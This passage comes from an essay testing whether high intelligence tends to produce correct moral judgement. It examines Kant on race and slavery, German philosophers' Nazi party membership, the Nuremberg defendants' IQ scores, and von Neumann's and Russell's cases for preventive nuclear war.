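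In an earlier article, Lu-Adler argues more persuasively that Kant could have thought slavery wrong in itself and still tolerated it as a stage in human progress, which he expected to be slow and full of misery. In notes from a 1792 lecture, Kant seems to concede that the slave trade is morally objectionable, but adds that it would have happened without the Europeans. Lu-Adler calls the remark ambiguous and does not claim to know that he privately condemned slavery. If he did, part of his failure was indifference to a wrong he recognised, so the case is a less pure example of mistaken moral judgement than it first appears.

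### Whether Kant changed his mind

Kleingeld argues that Kant abandoned the hierarchy in the mid-1790s. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant introduced "cosmopolitan right", a set of rules for how states and foreigners may treat each other, which allows people to visit foreign lands but not to conquer them. He accused European powers of having "counted the inhabitants as nothing" and described slavery on the Caribbean sugar islands as gruesome and calculated. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he added that settlers must not exploit the ignorance of native peoples when making contracts with them. He had earlier justified European rule by saying that other races could not govern themselves. Now he hoped that all peoples would live in peace under common laws, and Kleingeld infers that he had come to think them capable of it. The ranking is also missing from the version of his anthropology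 lectures he published in 1798.

Robert Bernasconi, an early critic of Kant's racism, said that he knew of no direct statement by Kant calling for the abolition of slavery or the slave trade. In reply to Kleingeld, he also argued that condemning the slave trade does not imply that the races have equal abilities. Lu-Adler adds that Kant's race essays were back in print from 1793 to 1799 with their insults unchanged. Kant criticises the trade in Africans in a draft of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, but the published text omits the passage. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he does mention Black slaves worked to death on the sugar islands, but Lu-Adler points out that he uses them only to illustrate why a free labourer must not sign a contract without limits.

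Lu-Adler also doubts Kant's motives. Kant wrote that "the worst of this" was that the colonial powers did not even profit from their violence, and that the sugar islands served mainly to train sailors for wars in Europe. Lu-Adler, like Inés Valdez before her, concludes that he was worried about peace among Europeans. Kleingeld answers that the sentence appears between fierce condemnations of injustice to the colonised, and that opponents of slavery often added practical arguments for readers whom moral arguments did not persuade. Kant issued no retraction, but he hardly ever announced that he had changed his mind about anything.

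Kleingeld makes the stronger case about colonialism, since a man concerned only for Europe had no need to write about horrifying injustice to Africans and Indians. Her claim that Kant abandoned the racial hierarchy is less secure, because it rests largely on what he stopped saying, and the ranking still appears in lecture notes from the winter of 1793–94. Even if he changed his mind in 1795, that would not alter what he believed when he wrote the *Groundwork*.

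### Finding a principle and seeing whom it covers

Others could use Kant's principle against his own opinions. Kleingeld notes that his defence of human dignity and his ban on using people merely as means were immensely influential in the fight against slavery and colonialism. Kant could plainly find a general moral principle, but in the 1780s he did not see that it should protect an African on a sugar plantation. Forster saw this much more clearly, though he was not a greater philosopher. He had spent years meeting people whom Kant knew only from books. Such contact is not enough by itself, since plantation owners saw their slaves every day. But the contrast between Kant and Forster suggests that finding principles and recognising who falls under them are separate skills, and that intelligence may help far more with the first. The tendency claim could then be true of finding principles but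 nearly false of recognising whom they protect.

Consistency alone would not have guaranteed that Kant reached the right view of slavery. If Kleingeld is right about the 1780s, his acceptance of slavery contradicted his formula of humanity. He could have resolved the contradiction by rejecting slavery or by restricting the formula to white people, which would have produced the doctrine that Mills attributes to him. Consistency did favor rejecting slavery somewhat, because Kant based human worth on reason and believed that all human beings have it. To exclude anyone, he would have had to give up one of those claims. Aristotle's theory put no comparable pressure on Aristotle.

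If Mills is right, Kant's racial hierarchy did not contradict his universal moral law, and reasoning more carefully from the same beliefs would not have changed his view. (Philosophers have since imagined fully consistent agents to pose the same problem more sharply.) Better evidence about the people he excluded could have corrected him, which would support the amended guarantee claim. But the correction would have been incomplete, because on McNulty's version of the reading, human beings who really cannot set their own ends, for example because of severe brain damage, would still lack moral worth. Aristotle's theory has the same gap. Consistency would also not have corrected Kant as Lu-Adler describes him, because he could consistently condemn slavery as a moralist and tolerate it as a philosopher of history.

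Kleingeld's account of the 1790s offers the most hopeful case for reasoning. She thinks it most plausible that Kant gave up the hierarchy while reworking his political philosophy after the French Revolution, though she admits that we may never know exactly what happened. If so, developing his own principles eventually led him to drop a belief that clashed with them. This took about ten years from the publication of the *Groundwork*, although Herder and Forster had challenged him near the start of that period. His views on women did not change similarly, and in the late 1790s he still assigned them a permanently dependent status.

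## Educated Nazis: German professors and the Nuremberg defendants

The tendency claim is about how often able people go wrong, and two thinkers, Aristotle and Kant, are too few to test it. Nazi Germany provides groups large enough to measure this. It had some of the best universities in the world in 1933, the party kept a card on each member, and almost everyone now agrees that the Nazi cause was evil.

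In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether a superintelligence could be indifferent to human beings. He calls the Second World War a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of whether intelligence and morality go together, and thinks it showed that they tend to. He grants that some Nazis had doctorates and prestigious chairs, but says that these people were "mostly mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, who both despised Hitler's ideas. He mentions Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan, who helped create quantum mechanics, as exceptions. The Allies had Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi, Alan Turing and John von Neumann, as well as the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. Aaronson thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer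 people.

That last point is weak evidence for the tendency claim. Many of the scientists on his list were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and Hitler's government would have driven them out whatever they thought about ethics. Tolerance may well bring a country talent even if the people it attracts are no wiser about morality than anyone else. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union. Aaronson's claim about the Nazi professors is more relevant, because it concerns people who had a choice.

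### How many philosophers joined

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his collaborators had found that ethics professors behave no better than comparable colleagues in everyday matters. Some critics replied that returning library books on time is trivial, and suggested that philosophers might still show greater wisdom than other people on great moral questions. Schwitzgebel calls this the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis. In *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* (2020), he looked at German philosophers, who should have been slower than other professors to support Hitler if the hypothesis is true.

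The evidence comes from George Leaman, who spent three years collecting information from the files of the Nazi party, the SS, the Gestapo and the education ministry. His *Contextual misreadings* (1991) lists each philosopher who taught at a German university between 1933 and 1945, with a short biography. From a later version of this list, Schwitzgebel counted 179 philosophers who by 1932 had the habilitation, a qualification beyond the doctorate that he compares to tenure.

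| What happened to them | Number | Share of all 179 | Share of the 157 non-Jews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the Nazi Party, or its paramilitary SA or SS | 58 | 32% | 37% |
| Did not join, and lost the right to teach, went to prison or suffered another severe penalty | 47 | 26% | 30% |
| Neither joined nor suffered a severe penalty | 52 | 29% | 33% |
| Could not join, being Jewish by the Nazi definition | 22 | 12% | – |

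Schwitzgebel compares the 32% with an estimate, from Jarausch and Arminger's *The German teaching profession and Nazi party membership* (1989), that 21–25% of all German professors joined the party. He concludes only that philosophers were not especially reluctant to embrace Nazism, not that they were keener on it than other professors. This caution is right, because the 58 include a few men who joined the SA or SS but not the party, and Schwitzgebel has no list of other professors to match Leaman's. The regime may also have put more pressure on some disciplines than on others. The 37% should be compared with the 21–25% only if that estimate also leaves out Jews.

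Philosophers seem to have joined the Nazi party at least about as often as other men. Leaman's own figure is higher, at 79 party members among the 175 philosophers who did not emigrate (45%), partly because he includes men who got their posts under the Nazis. DrBicuspid's *Maxillofacial surgery's dark past in Nazi Germany* gives about the same percentage for doctors, and calls medicine by far the most Nazified profession. For *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) digitised nearly all the surviving membership cards and found that about one adult in six joined. But the philosophers were all men, and so were most party members. The share among adult men must have been well above a sixth, though it cannot have been much more than a third.

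After the war, many former party members said they had been forced to join. The 52 philosophers who did not join and did not suffer for it, whom Schwitzgebel calls "coasters", are good evidence against this. Most of them were not old men about to retire. Of the 107 non-Jewish philosophers who had qualified before 1933 and were still teaching after 1940, 30% were coasters. Most coasters did belong to the Nazi teachers' organisation, so professors may have needed to show some loyalty, but they did not have to join the party. The National Interest's *The Truth About Hitler's Army* reports that the political scientist Jürgen Falter also found no evidence of forced membership. Almost half a million people resigned from the party during the dictatorship, though Leaman knows of no philosopher who did.

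Not every professor outside the Nazi Party opposed the government. Leaman says that some of its strong supporters, such as Hans Freyer and Max Wundt, never joined the party. Narziss Ach applied in 1933, but the party turned him down because his wife had a Jewish great-grandfather.

### Philosophers who resisted

The count is compatible with a different version of the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis, in which philosophy helps a minority to resist. Nearly a third of the non-Jewish philosophers suffered severe penalties. The regime executed one for resistance, and two died in concentration camps. Some of the others had taken a stand, and some had Jewish relatives or a political past that the Nazis would not tolerate. Schwitzgebel cannot say how many belong in each group, and he has seen no comparable figures for other disciplines. If, for example, only 15% of other professors suffered such penalties,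 philosophers could be over-represented among both the Nazis and their opponents.

Kant's followers were divided over Nazism. The philosopher Hans Jonas recalled that Julius Ebbinghaus, a strict Kantian who had refused to compromise with the regime, told him after the war that he could not have survived those years without Kant. But a 1935 preface, translated by Schwitzgebel and a colleague, dedicated the journal *Kant-Studien* to the "German Revolution". Its author, a professor at Kant's own university in Königsberg, borrowed Kant's famous phrase about limiting knowledge to make room for faith and applied it to the new Reich.

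Schwitzgebel finds a similar failure in 1914, when philosophers in Germany, Britain and France mostly greeted the First World War with enthusiasm. Russell opposed the war, lost his academic post and went to prison. His co-author Alfred North Whitehead rebuked him for opposing it. Support for the war is a less clear test than support for Nazism, because someone who believed his country was defending itself could support the war while recognizing its horrors. Still, the philosophers' enthusiasm does not suggest that they had unusual foresight.

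### The Nuremberg intelligence tests

IQ scores are available for a smaller group, the leading Nazis at the first Nuremberg trial in 1945–46. Gustave Gilbert, the prison psychologist, gave the defendants an IQ test. *The Nuremberg Diary* (Gilbert, 1947) records his conversations with them, which he wrote down immediately afterwards. Famous Trials, a website about notable court cases, lists scores for 21 of the defendants, ranging from 106 to 143. The mean is 128, and about 97% of people score lower than that. The table groups the scores by the tribunal's verdict.

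| Verdict | Men | Mean IQ | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | 3 | 136 | 130 (Fritzsche) | 143 (Schacht) |
| Prison | 7 | 128 | 120 (Hess) | 138 (Dönitz) |
| Death | 11 | 126 | 106 (Streicher) | 141 (Seyss-Inquart) |

The averages fall as the sentences get harsher, but this gives little support to the tendency claim. Three acquittals are far too few to show a trend, and the judges were deciding legal guilt rather than moral insight. Franz von Papen, one of the three acquitted, had helped Hitler consolidate his power. A German court later convicted the other two.

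Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, had the highest score. He was 68, and the test rated each man against people of his own age, so an older man could get a higher IQ than a younger one who had done better on the questions. Schacht supported Hitler's appointment as chancellor and financed German rearmament, but he also spent about the last ten months of the war in prisons and concentration camps, suspected of plotting against Hitler. He is therefore a poor example of a genius who believed in mass murder. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who scored 141, is a better example. He governed the occupied Netherlands, where he ruthlessly suppressed opposition and most of the Jewish population died.

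These scores rule out stupidity as an explanation of what these men did. They also count against the guarantee claim, unless it requires more intelligence than nearly all of these men had. They do not show that Nazism appealed to clever people. Ministers, admirals and bank presidents are usually able, whatever government they serve, because they have to compete for their posts. Testing the tendency claim would require scores for similar people who refused to serve Hitler.

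Insanity is not the explanation either. According to Jewish Currents, Gilbert and the army psychiatrist Douglas Kelley both considered the defendants they interviewed legally sane, though they disagreed about the defendants' personalities. Gilbert thought them ruthless and narcissistic. If he was right, some of them may not have cared about morality, in which case they are not clear cases of moral error.

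The defendants' statements to Gilbert varied widely. Julius Streicher, who published an anti-Semitic newspaper, still insisted that he alone had clearly seen "the Jewish menace". Hermann Göring said he had joined the party because it was revolutionary, not for "the ideological stuff". Walther Funk, the economics minister, said that signing the laws that took property from Jews made him "morally guilty" and that he should have resigned in 1938. If Funk already thought so in 1938, he lacked courage rather than moral insight. But the defendants were on trial for their lives, and remorse might have helped them. Streicher's statement is easier to trust because it could only hurt him, though he also had the lowest intelligence test score of the defendants.

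### Whether the Nazi professors were mediocrities

Testing Aaronson's claim properly would require a measure of each scholar's quality before 1933, such as citations or prizes, and a record of whether he later joined the Nazi Party. No published study seems to have made this comparison. Such a study would also have to account for the regime's dismissals, which could make Nazi professors look mediocre even if ability had no influence on who joined.

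Suppose a profession has 100 scholars, 20 of them outstanding. The regime bars 8 of the outstanding scholars and 5 of the others because they are Jewish, and a third of those left join the party. The party gains 4 outstanding scholars and 25 ordinary ones. Only 14% of these new members are outstanding, compared with 20% of the original profession, even though outstanding and ordinary scholars who were free to join did so at the same rate. The regime's promotions then made Nazi academics look even weaker. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* (2025) says that the regime put ideological loyalty before academic qualifications when it chose university leaders, so the best-known Nazi academics may have been weaker scholars than the average academic in the party.

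Research on other groups offers Aaronson little help. Blum and de Bromhead (2017), in *Rise and Fall in the Third Reich*, used records of German soldiers to compare sons' occupations with their fathers'. Men with higher-status occupations than their fathers were more likely to belong to Nazi organisations, especially the party and the SS. One possible reason is that driven or capable people were more inclined to join. Bosshart and colleagues found that SS members were better educated than ordinary party members, and also more fanatical, judging by how often they wore Nazi insignia in their membership photographs. The difference in education is partly explained by the SS requiring education for its higher ranks. Neither upward mobility nor a good education makes someone a first-rate scholar, so Aaronson could accept both findings.

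He would have more difficulty with the eminent academics who supported the Nazis. Max Weinreich's book *Hitler's Professors*, quoted in a World Socialist Web Site (2017) review, describes most of the academics it discusses as "people of long and high standing", some of them world famous. The physicist Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate, had supported Hitler's failed putsch in 1923. Johannes Stark, another Nobel-winning physicist, joined Lenard in attacking relativity as Jewish science. Jordan and Oswald Teichmüller both became party members and stormtroopers. Teichmüller led a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures and later founded an important branch of geometry that bears his name.

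Lenard and Stark partly fit Aaronson's description, since their best work was long past and they resented Einstein. But Jordan and Teichmüller were not second-rate. The opponents also included eminent scholars such as Planck and Hilbert. Lists like these show that the highest scientific ability is compatible with Nazism, but they cannot show which way the ablest scholars leaned overall, because anyone compiling one can stop when it looks long enough.

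### Ambition, belief and Heidegger

We cannot tell from a party card whether its owner believed in Nazism, but the date of joining is one clue. Before 1933 a member risked his reputation for a party that might never win power. Then 1.75 million people joined in the three months after Hitler became chancellor, and the party, suspecting opportunism, almost stopped admitting members until 1937. In Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party* (2026), Matthias Weigand, who helped digitise the cards, compares the process to a riot, in which the first person to throw a stone is always a radical but the last may not be.

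Schwitzgebel looks for philosophers who did more than they had to. Thirty of the 179 joined the SA or SS or worked with Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief racial theorist. Schwitzgebel takes joining the SA or SS to show either enthusiasm or unusual opportunism, so even this measure cannot distinguish believers from opportunists.

The distinction between believers and careerists matters less than it might seem. A professor who joins for a promotion, knowing that he ought not to, has made no moral error. But many careerists tell themselves that joining is harmless, or that anyone in their position would do it, and that is also a moral error, though a different one from the believer's.

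Martin Heidegger believed in Nazism. By 1933 he was one of the most influential philosophers of the century, and that April his colleagues elected him rector of Freiburg University. T-invariant's *Scientists Who Created the Future* (2024) reports that of 93 professors, 13 could not vote because they were Jewish, 24 stayed away, two abstained and one voted against him. Ten days after taking office he joined the Nazi Party. In December he wrote to party officials to denounce a colleague, Eduard Baumgarten, whose association with Jews and "Americanization" he considered politically suspect.

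Leaman compared Heidegger with the other philosophers who served as rectors and concluded that he "was not merely an opportunist". The others adapted to Nazism, whereas Heidegger tried to create his own version of it. In a 1935 lecture he spoke of the movement's "inner truth and greatness". As Hudson Institute's *Being and Naziness* points out, he chose to keep the phrase when he later published the lecture, though by then it could not help his career.

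Aaronson thinks Heidegger is exactly the sort of philosopher who would become a Nazi, and that the Allies had all the philosophers "who wrote clearly and made sense". Gottlob Frege, who invented modern logic, wrote as clearly as any philosopher has. PopMatters' book review *Although Contemptuous of Theory, Hitler Fancied Himself a Philosopher* counts him among Hitler's supporters. In a private diary from 1924, Frege cited Hitler with approval and regretted that Jews had the same political rights as other Germans. He died in 1925, so he never had to decide whether to serve the regime and can't be blamed for what it did. But the diary is unusually good evidence of what he thought, because he was 75 and retired, was writing for himself, and could gain nothing by praising a failed rebel. His case suggests that skill in reasoning does not protect people from moral error.

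### What they believed about Jews and Germans

Leaman thinks his records are evidence against the theory that people support fascism out of "simple stupidity, ignorance or confusion", a phrase he takes from an earlier study of prejudice. They are evidence against stupidity as the explanation, but educated people can be ignorant about particular things, and Nazism depended on false beliefs. Many Germans thought that Jews and socialists had caused the defeat of 1918 by betraying the army. Leaman reports that philosophers found it easier to accept the dismissal of Jewish colleagues because they widely believed that "International Jewry" would immediately find those colleagues jobs abroad.

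A professor who joined the Nazi Party in May 1933 also did not know that the regime would murder millions of people. Schwitzgebel says Hitler had already proclaimed genocidal aims in *Mein Kampf*, but historians disagree about how early Hitler planned the killings, and probably few readers foresaw them. The professor did know, however, that the government had opened a concentration camp for its political opponents and was dismissing Jews from the universities.

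Lack of information is a weaker excuse for these professors than for Aristotle or even Kant, because the professors had worked beside the people they were wrong about. Anyone who wondered whether a dismissed colleague had found a post abroad could have written to ask him. Each dismissal also left a vacancy, which made it convenient to believe that the colleague had found work elsewhere, so motivated reasoning probably sustained some of these false beliefs.

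Refuting the biological claims in Rosenberg's books would not have been enough to correct every educated Nazi, because some did not rely on those claims. Rosenberg thought that descent fixed a person's race and rank, but Leaman shows that several intellectuals who supported the regime rejected this. The philosopher Erich Rothacker kept the racial hierarchy but thought that membership of a race depended on culture and strength of will. Heidegger defined Germans by their language, and thought that its kinship with ancient Greek gave them special access to truth that justified ruling other peoples.

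## John von Neumann and the case for preventive nuclear war

John von Neumann worked for the side that defeated Hitler, and Aaronson names him among its first-rate minds. Within a few years he reportedly wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. He is the usual example of extreme cognitive ability, and people who write about superintelligence sometimes use him as a yardstick for it. He co-founded game theory, the mathematical study of how rational players should act when the outcome depends on one another's choices, and he helped design the atomic bomb. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in Life magazine, quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated "a species superior to that of man".

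It is hard to say whether von Neumann's support for preventive nuclear war was a moral error, because he may have shared his critics' values and only misjudged what the Soviet Union would do. By contrast, almost everyone now agrees that Aristotle was wrong about slavery and Heidegger about Nazism.

### What he advocated, and how we know

According to Blair, von Neumann urged the United States after World War II to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. He thought world government was inevitable, but impossible while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. He said war with the Russians was "not a question of whether but when". According to Blair, he said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He added that if you said five o'clock, he would ask why not one.

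The date is odd, because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so by 1950 it was too late to strike before the Soviets had one. Either the remark is older than Blair thought, or von Neumann had moved to a different argument, that America should strike while it was still well ahead. Others were making that argument, which Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarised as the claim that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater.

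The evidence for the remark is poor. Blair does not say who heard it, and von Neumann was dead when Life printed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that another famous story in the obituary, in which von Neumann solves in his head a problem too hard for the computers of the day, also has no named source. Later retellings make the quotation look more reliable than it is. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* dates the Life article to 1950, when von Neumann could have corrected it, and The Guardian Weekly's *Number cruncher* says he made the remark to the magazine himself. A reviewer in The New Republic notes that von Neumann liked to provoke people and may have said it for effect.

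The evidence for von Neumann's general attitude is better. In MacTutor's *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled that after the war von Neumann was "for a Pax Americana", a peace kept by American power. In 1954 von Neumann testified at the hearing on whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. In the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he says that he had favoured a "very accelerated" programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Asked whether Oppenheimer had thought it immoral to develop the weapon, he described his own view as "quite hard boiled". He was talking about building the hydrogen bomb, although people sometimes take the phrase as a comment on preventive war, which does not come up in his published testimony. He did say that, in the Los Alamos years, he would have put the probability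 of war with Russia within ten years as high.

Von Neumann seems to have changed his mind later, as Literary Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove* and a review in Business Standard both report. Their account fits his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which he recommends a long series of small, correct decisions and calls for "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He revised a moral judgement if he came to think that such an attack would be wrong even if it worked. But he may have given up the idea because the Soviet arsenal had grown, in which case he revised only a forecast.

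### The arithmetic of striking first

Astral Codex Ten reconstructs von Neumann's reasoning from the minimax principle, which he had made central to game theory. Under this principle, a player assumes that the opponent will make the move that best serves the opponent at the player's expense, and plans for it. In the late 1940s neither side could have retaliated after a successful surprise attack, so whoever attacked first would win. By this reasoning, a Soviet government with atomic bombs would attack, so America's best move was to attack before it had them.

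Von Neumann was well placed to see this argument's weaknesses. Minimax suits games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but two countries that avoid a nuclear war are both better off than two that fight one. Minimax also leaves out how likely the worst outcome is. A better argument for the strike would weigh each outcome by its probability, as von Neumann habitually did. In *John von Neumann, 1903-1957*, Ulam remembers him as a young lecturer in Germany calculating the expected number of professorial vacancies.

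The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that striking first kills 10 million people for certain and prevents any later war. Waiting kills nobody now, but carries a probability *p* of a war that kills 300 million. The expected deaths from waiting are *p* × 300 million, so striking first minimises expected deaths only if

*p* × 300 million > 10 million, which means *p* > 10/300, or about 3.3%.

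Striking first looks better at a 5% risk of war, when waiting would lead to 15 million expected deaths, but waiting looks better at 2%, when the figure falls to 6 million. Someone who thought war was only a matter of time would put the risk far above the threshold at which striking first looks better. But that threshold changes greatly with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Kind of assumption | Striking first comes out better only if the risk of war exceeds |
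|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3% |
| The later war would kill 30 million | Forecast | 33% |
| The strike would kill 30 million, because the Soviets fight back | Forecast | 10% |
| The strike would leave a 10% chance of the larger war anyway | Forecast | 13.3% |
| Killing someone is ten times as bad as failing to prevent a death | Moral | 33% |
| Killing someone is at least thirty times as bad | Moral | No risk is high enough |
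| A Soviet life counts for a tenth of any other (all the strike's victims and half of the later war's are Soviet) | Moral | 0.6% |

The original example makes two moral assumptions: that the total number of deaths settles the matter, and that killing people is no worse than failing to prevent the same number of deaths. The strike would certainly kill the 10 million, most of whom had no say in Stalin's plans, whereas the 300 million might never have been in danger. Anyone who believes it is always wrong to kill innocent people on purpose can accept every forecast in the table and still reject the strike.

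The example also counts only deaths. Von Neumann's daughter Marina, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought his hard line came from a belief in political freedom and a strong sense of its fragility. If life under Soviet rule also counts as a great loss, the case for striking becomes stronger. Weighing that loss requires both a forecast of how likely Soviet rule was and a moral judgment about how many deaths would be justified to prevent it.

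Someone could have shared all of von Neumann's values and still opposed a strike on the Soviet Union in 1950 on military grounds. Time magazine concluded that if America struck, the Soviet army would take Western Europe, and America would then have to bomb the region, invade it or leave it to the communists. The magazine called preventive war "military nonsense", whether or not it was morally wrong.

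### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, reached a related position for different reasons. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, describes him as a "non-absolute" pacifist who thought wars were evils to be prevented but a few were necessary. Russell was also a socialist and had no wish to defend capitalism. He wanted a world government with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to it.

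Russell's position changed between 1945 and 1948. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins 1994) distinguishes three positions: that the West should simply attack, that it should threaten to attack and expect the Soviets to give way, and that it should make the threat and expect them to refuse. In September 1945 Russell wrote in a letter that an American war on Russia was the one thing that could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. American Heritage cites this letter as if it were a call for war. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly supported a threat that he expected to succeed. In December 1947, for example, he said that the West should offer Russia membership of an alliance and go to war if it refused, but that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

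He became less hopeful in 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet refusal to put atomic energy under international control. That May he endorsed the threat in a private letter to Walter Marseille, but added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

The same invented numbers show how much depended on Russell's forecast of the Soviet response. If the Soviets have an 80% chance of yielding, and refusal leads to a war that kills 10 million, the threat carries 2 million expected deaths and is better than waiting whenever the risk of a later war exceeds about 0.7%. If they will almost certainly refuse, the threshold returns to nearly 3.3%, and the threat is hardly different from an attack. Russell could therefore have gone from supporting a fairly safe bluff to supporting near-certain war without changing his values.

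Scholars disagree about whether to call Russell's public position preventive war. Douglas Lackey argued that an ultimatum demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty was practically a call for war. Perkins replied that Russell wanted it to give up only the right to arm itself and make war, and that it could keep its own form of government. Lackey stood by his view in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*. Blitz prefers the term "conditional threat of war", and Perkins answers that the label doesn't matter so long as people understand the policy. Russell later admitted that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Anyone who sincerely issues such an ultimatum has accepted killing people if it is refused.

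Some of his contemporaries found this unacceptable. Andrew Bone records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements as incompatible with being its president.

Russell later became one of the best-known opponents of nuclear weapons. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* is about the manifesto against them that he wrote and published in 1955 with Albert Einstein's endorsement. Blitz argues that Russell's aims stayed the same, although it looks as if he had discovered that he had been morally wrong. He still wanted peace through world government, but he changed his mind about what stood in the way, first blaming the Soviet Union, then the arms race and finally the United States. As late as 1959 he said of his earlier policy, "I don't repent of it." In 1948 he had called submission to the Soviets unthinkable, but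 by the late 1950s he preferred it to war. By then both sides had hydrogen bombs and a war would have killed far more people, so the same values could support both opinions.

Einstein disagreed with Russell in the 1940s, although he also wanted world government and disliked the Soviet dictatorship. He proposed inviting the Russians to join, going ahead without them if they refused, and continuing to try to win them over. Blitz attributes the difference partly to Einstein's less negative view of the Soviet Union, which was in part a disagreement about facts. The two men also disagreed morally about when war is justified. Einstein's standard was stricter and required an enemy that aimed to destroy life as such.

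### Bad forecast or bad value

Von Neumann had reasons to expect another war. He had lived through two world wars, and his family had fled a communist takeover of Hungary when he was fifteen. The Nazis then destroyed the German universities where he had made his name. Many others expected war too. *The Great Dilemma*, a 1957 typescript, says that after 1945 people increasingly thought all-out war between America and Russia was probable. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread, although American leaders were often cryptic about it because it meant striking first. Perkins mentions secret Pentagon plans from 1946 to 1950 for surprise nuclear attacks. All this makes von Neumann's forecast understandable, but it is weaker evidence that the forecast was right, because frightened people in the same country tend to copy one another's fears.

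His certainty is harder to defend. "Not whether but when" ruled out the possibility that each side would be too afraid of retaliation to attack. He also assumed that Soviet leaders would reason like game theorists, at a time when hardly anyone had heard of game theory. Ulam thought his friend was perhaps inclined to take "a too exclusively rational point of view" about historical events. Another problem is that the same arithmetic would have given Soviet leaders a reason to strike first if they also put the risk of war above 3.3%. Each side's fear of the other would then have raised the risk that both were trying to estimate.

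The New Republic objects that such thinking "could discount the lives of civilians", but it need not. The basic example gives Soviet and American lives equal weight and still favours an attack at quite low levels of risk. The deeper objection is that this reasoning treats killing 10 million people as a harm like any other. Von Neumann's reported joke about the hour of the attack suggests that he did not feel the gravity of those deaths, but he may never have made it, and it is poor evidence of what he judged to be right.

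Two hypothetical cases would help to separate von Neumann's forecast from his values. If he would still have wanted to attack when he thought the risk of war was only 1%, that would suggest that something other than saving lives was driving him. If he would not have accepted the deaths of 10 million *Americans* to remove the same danger, that would suggest that he valued Soviet lives less. We can answer questions of this kind about Aristotle because he left a treatise, but we have too few of von Neumann's remarks to answer them about him.

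Von Neumann is therefore a weaker counterexample to the claim that great intelligence rules out moral error than his fame suggests. If only the total number of deaths matters and his forecast was reasonable, he may have made no moral error. But if it is wrong to kill innocent people even to prevent more deaths, he made a grave moral error, and better information about Stalin would have changed his policy without correcting the principle behind it. Philosophers still disagree about which view is right. Their disagreement is also a problem for the claim, since there are very able people on both sides and, if there is a fact of the matter, some of them are wrong.

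### What the absence of nuclear war proves

No nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union followed, but how strongly that counts against von Neumann depends on how likely he thought war was. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of war at 90% and another at 10%. Peace was nine times as likely on the second forecast as on the first, so it is good evidence against the view that war was nearly certain. But if one had said 5% and the other 2%, peace was 95% likely on one forecast and 98% likely on the other, so it is almost no evidence of who was right. In the original example, the forecaster who said 5% would have attacked and the one who said 2% would have waited.

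The fact that the peace held also does not show that it was safe. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, describe implicit or explicit nuclear threats as the default position of nuclear states for decades, with explicit threats becoming rare only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Evidence about Soviet intentions would be more useful, but much of it comes from too late a period. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* presents interviews suggesting that Soviet leaders understood that nuclear war would be catastrophic, even while they prepared for one. The study covers 1965 to 1985, when America could have retaliated massively, so it cannot show what Stalin would have done in 1950 if he could have won with a single strike.

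Von Neumann helped create the fear of retaliation that may have kept the peace, since Blair credits his study groups with rescuing the American long-range missile programme in 1954. If that fear did keep the peace, he overlooked a better option in the 1940s, but the danger he saw may still have been real. No outcome could have tested his moral assumptions. If war had come in 1955 and killed 300 million people, his forecast would have been right, but someone who thinks it wrong to kill 10 million innocent people to prevent such a war could still have opposed a preventive attack.

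## High scorers and ethics professors: what studies have measured

Measuring intelligence and morality across a large group of people can test the tendency claim in a way that a single case such as von Neumann's cannot. In 1941 a writer named Wiggam thought such measurements had settled the matter, and wrote that "as man evolves in intelligence the higher he becomes in moral character". Part of his evidence came from a project that tested more than 10,000 pupils aged 8 to 16 for lying, cheating and stealing. The brighter children were more honest. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of the research since then, notes that Wiggam gave no data on whether his moral tests were reliable. It describes the later studies as few and contradictory.

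Honesty at school is also conduct rather than judgement, and a bright child may cheat less because he has less need to.

### The Defining Issues Test

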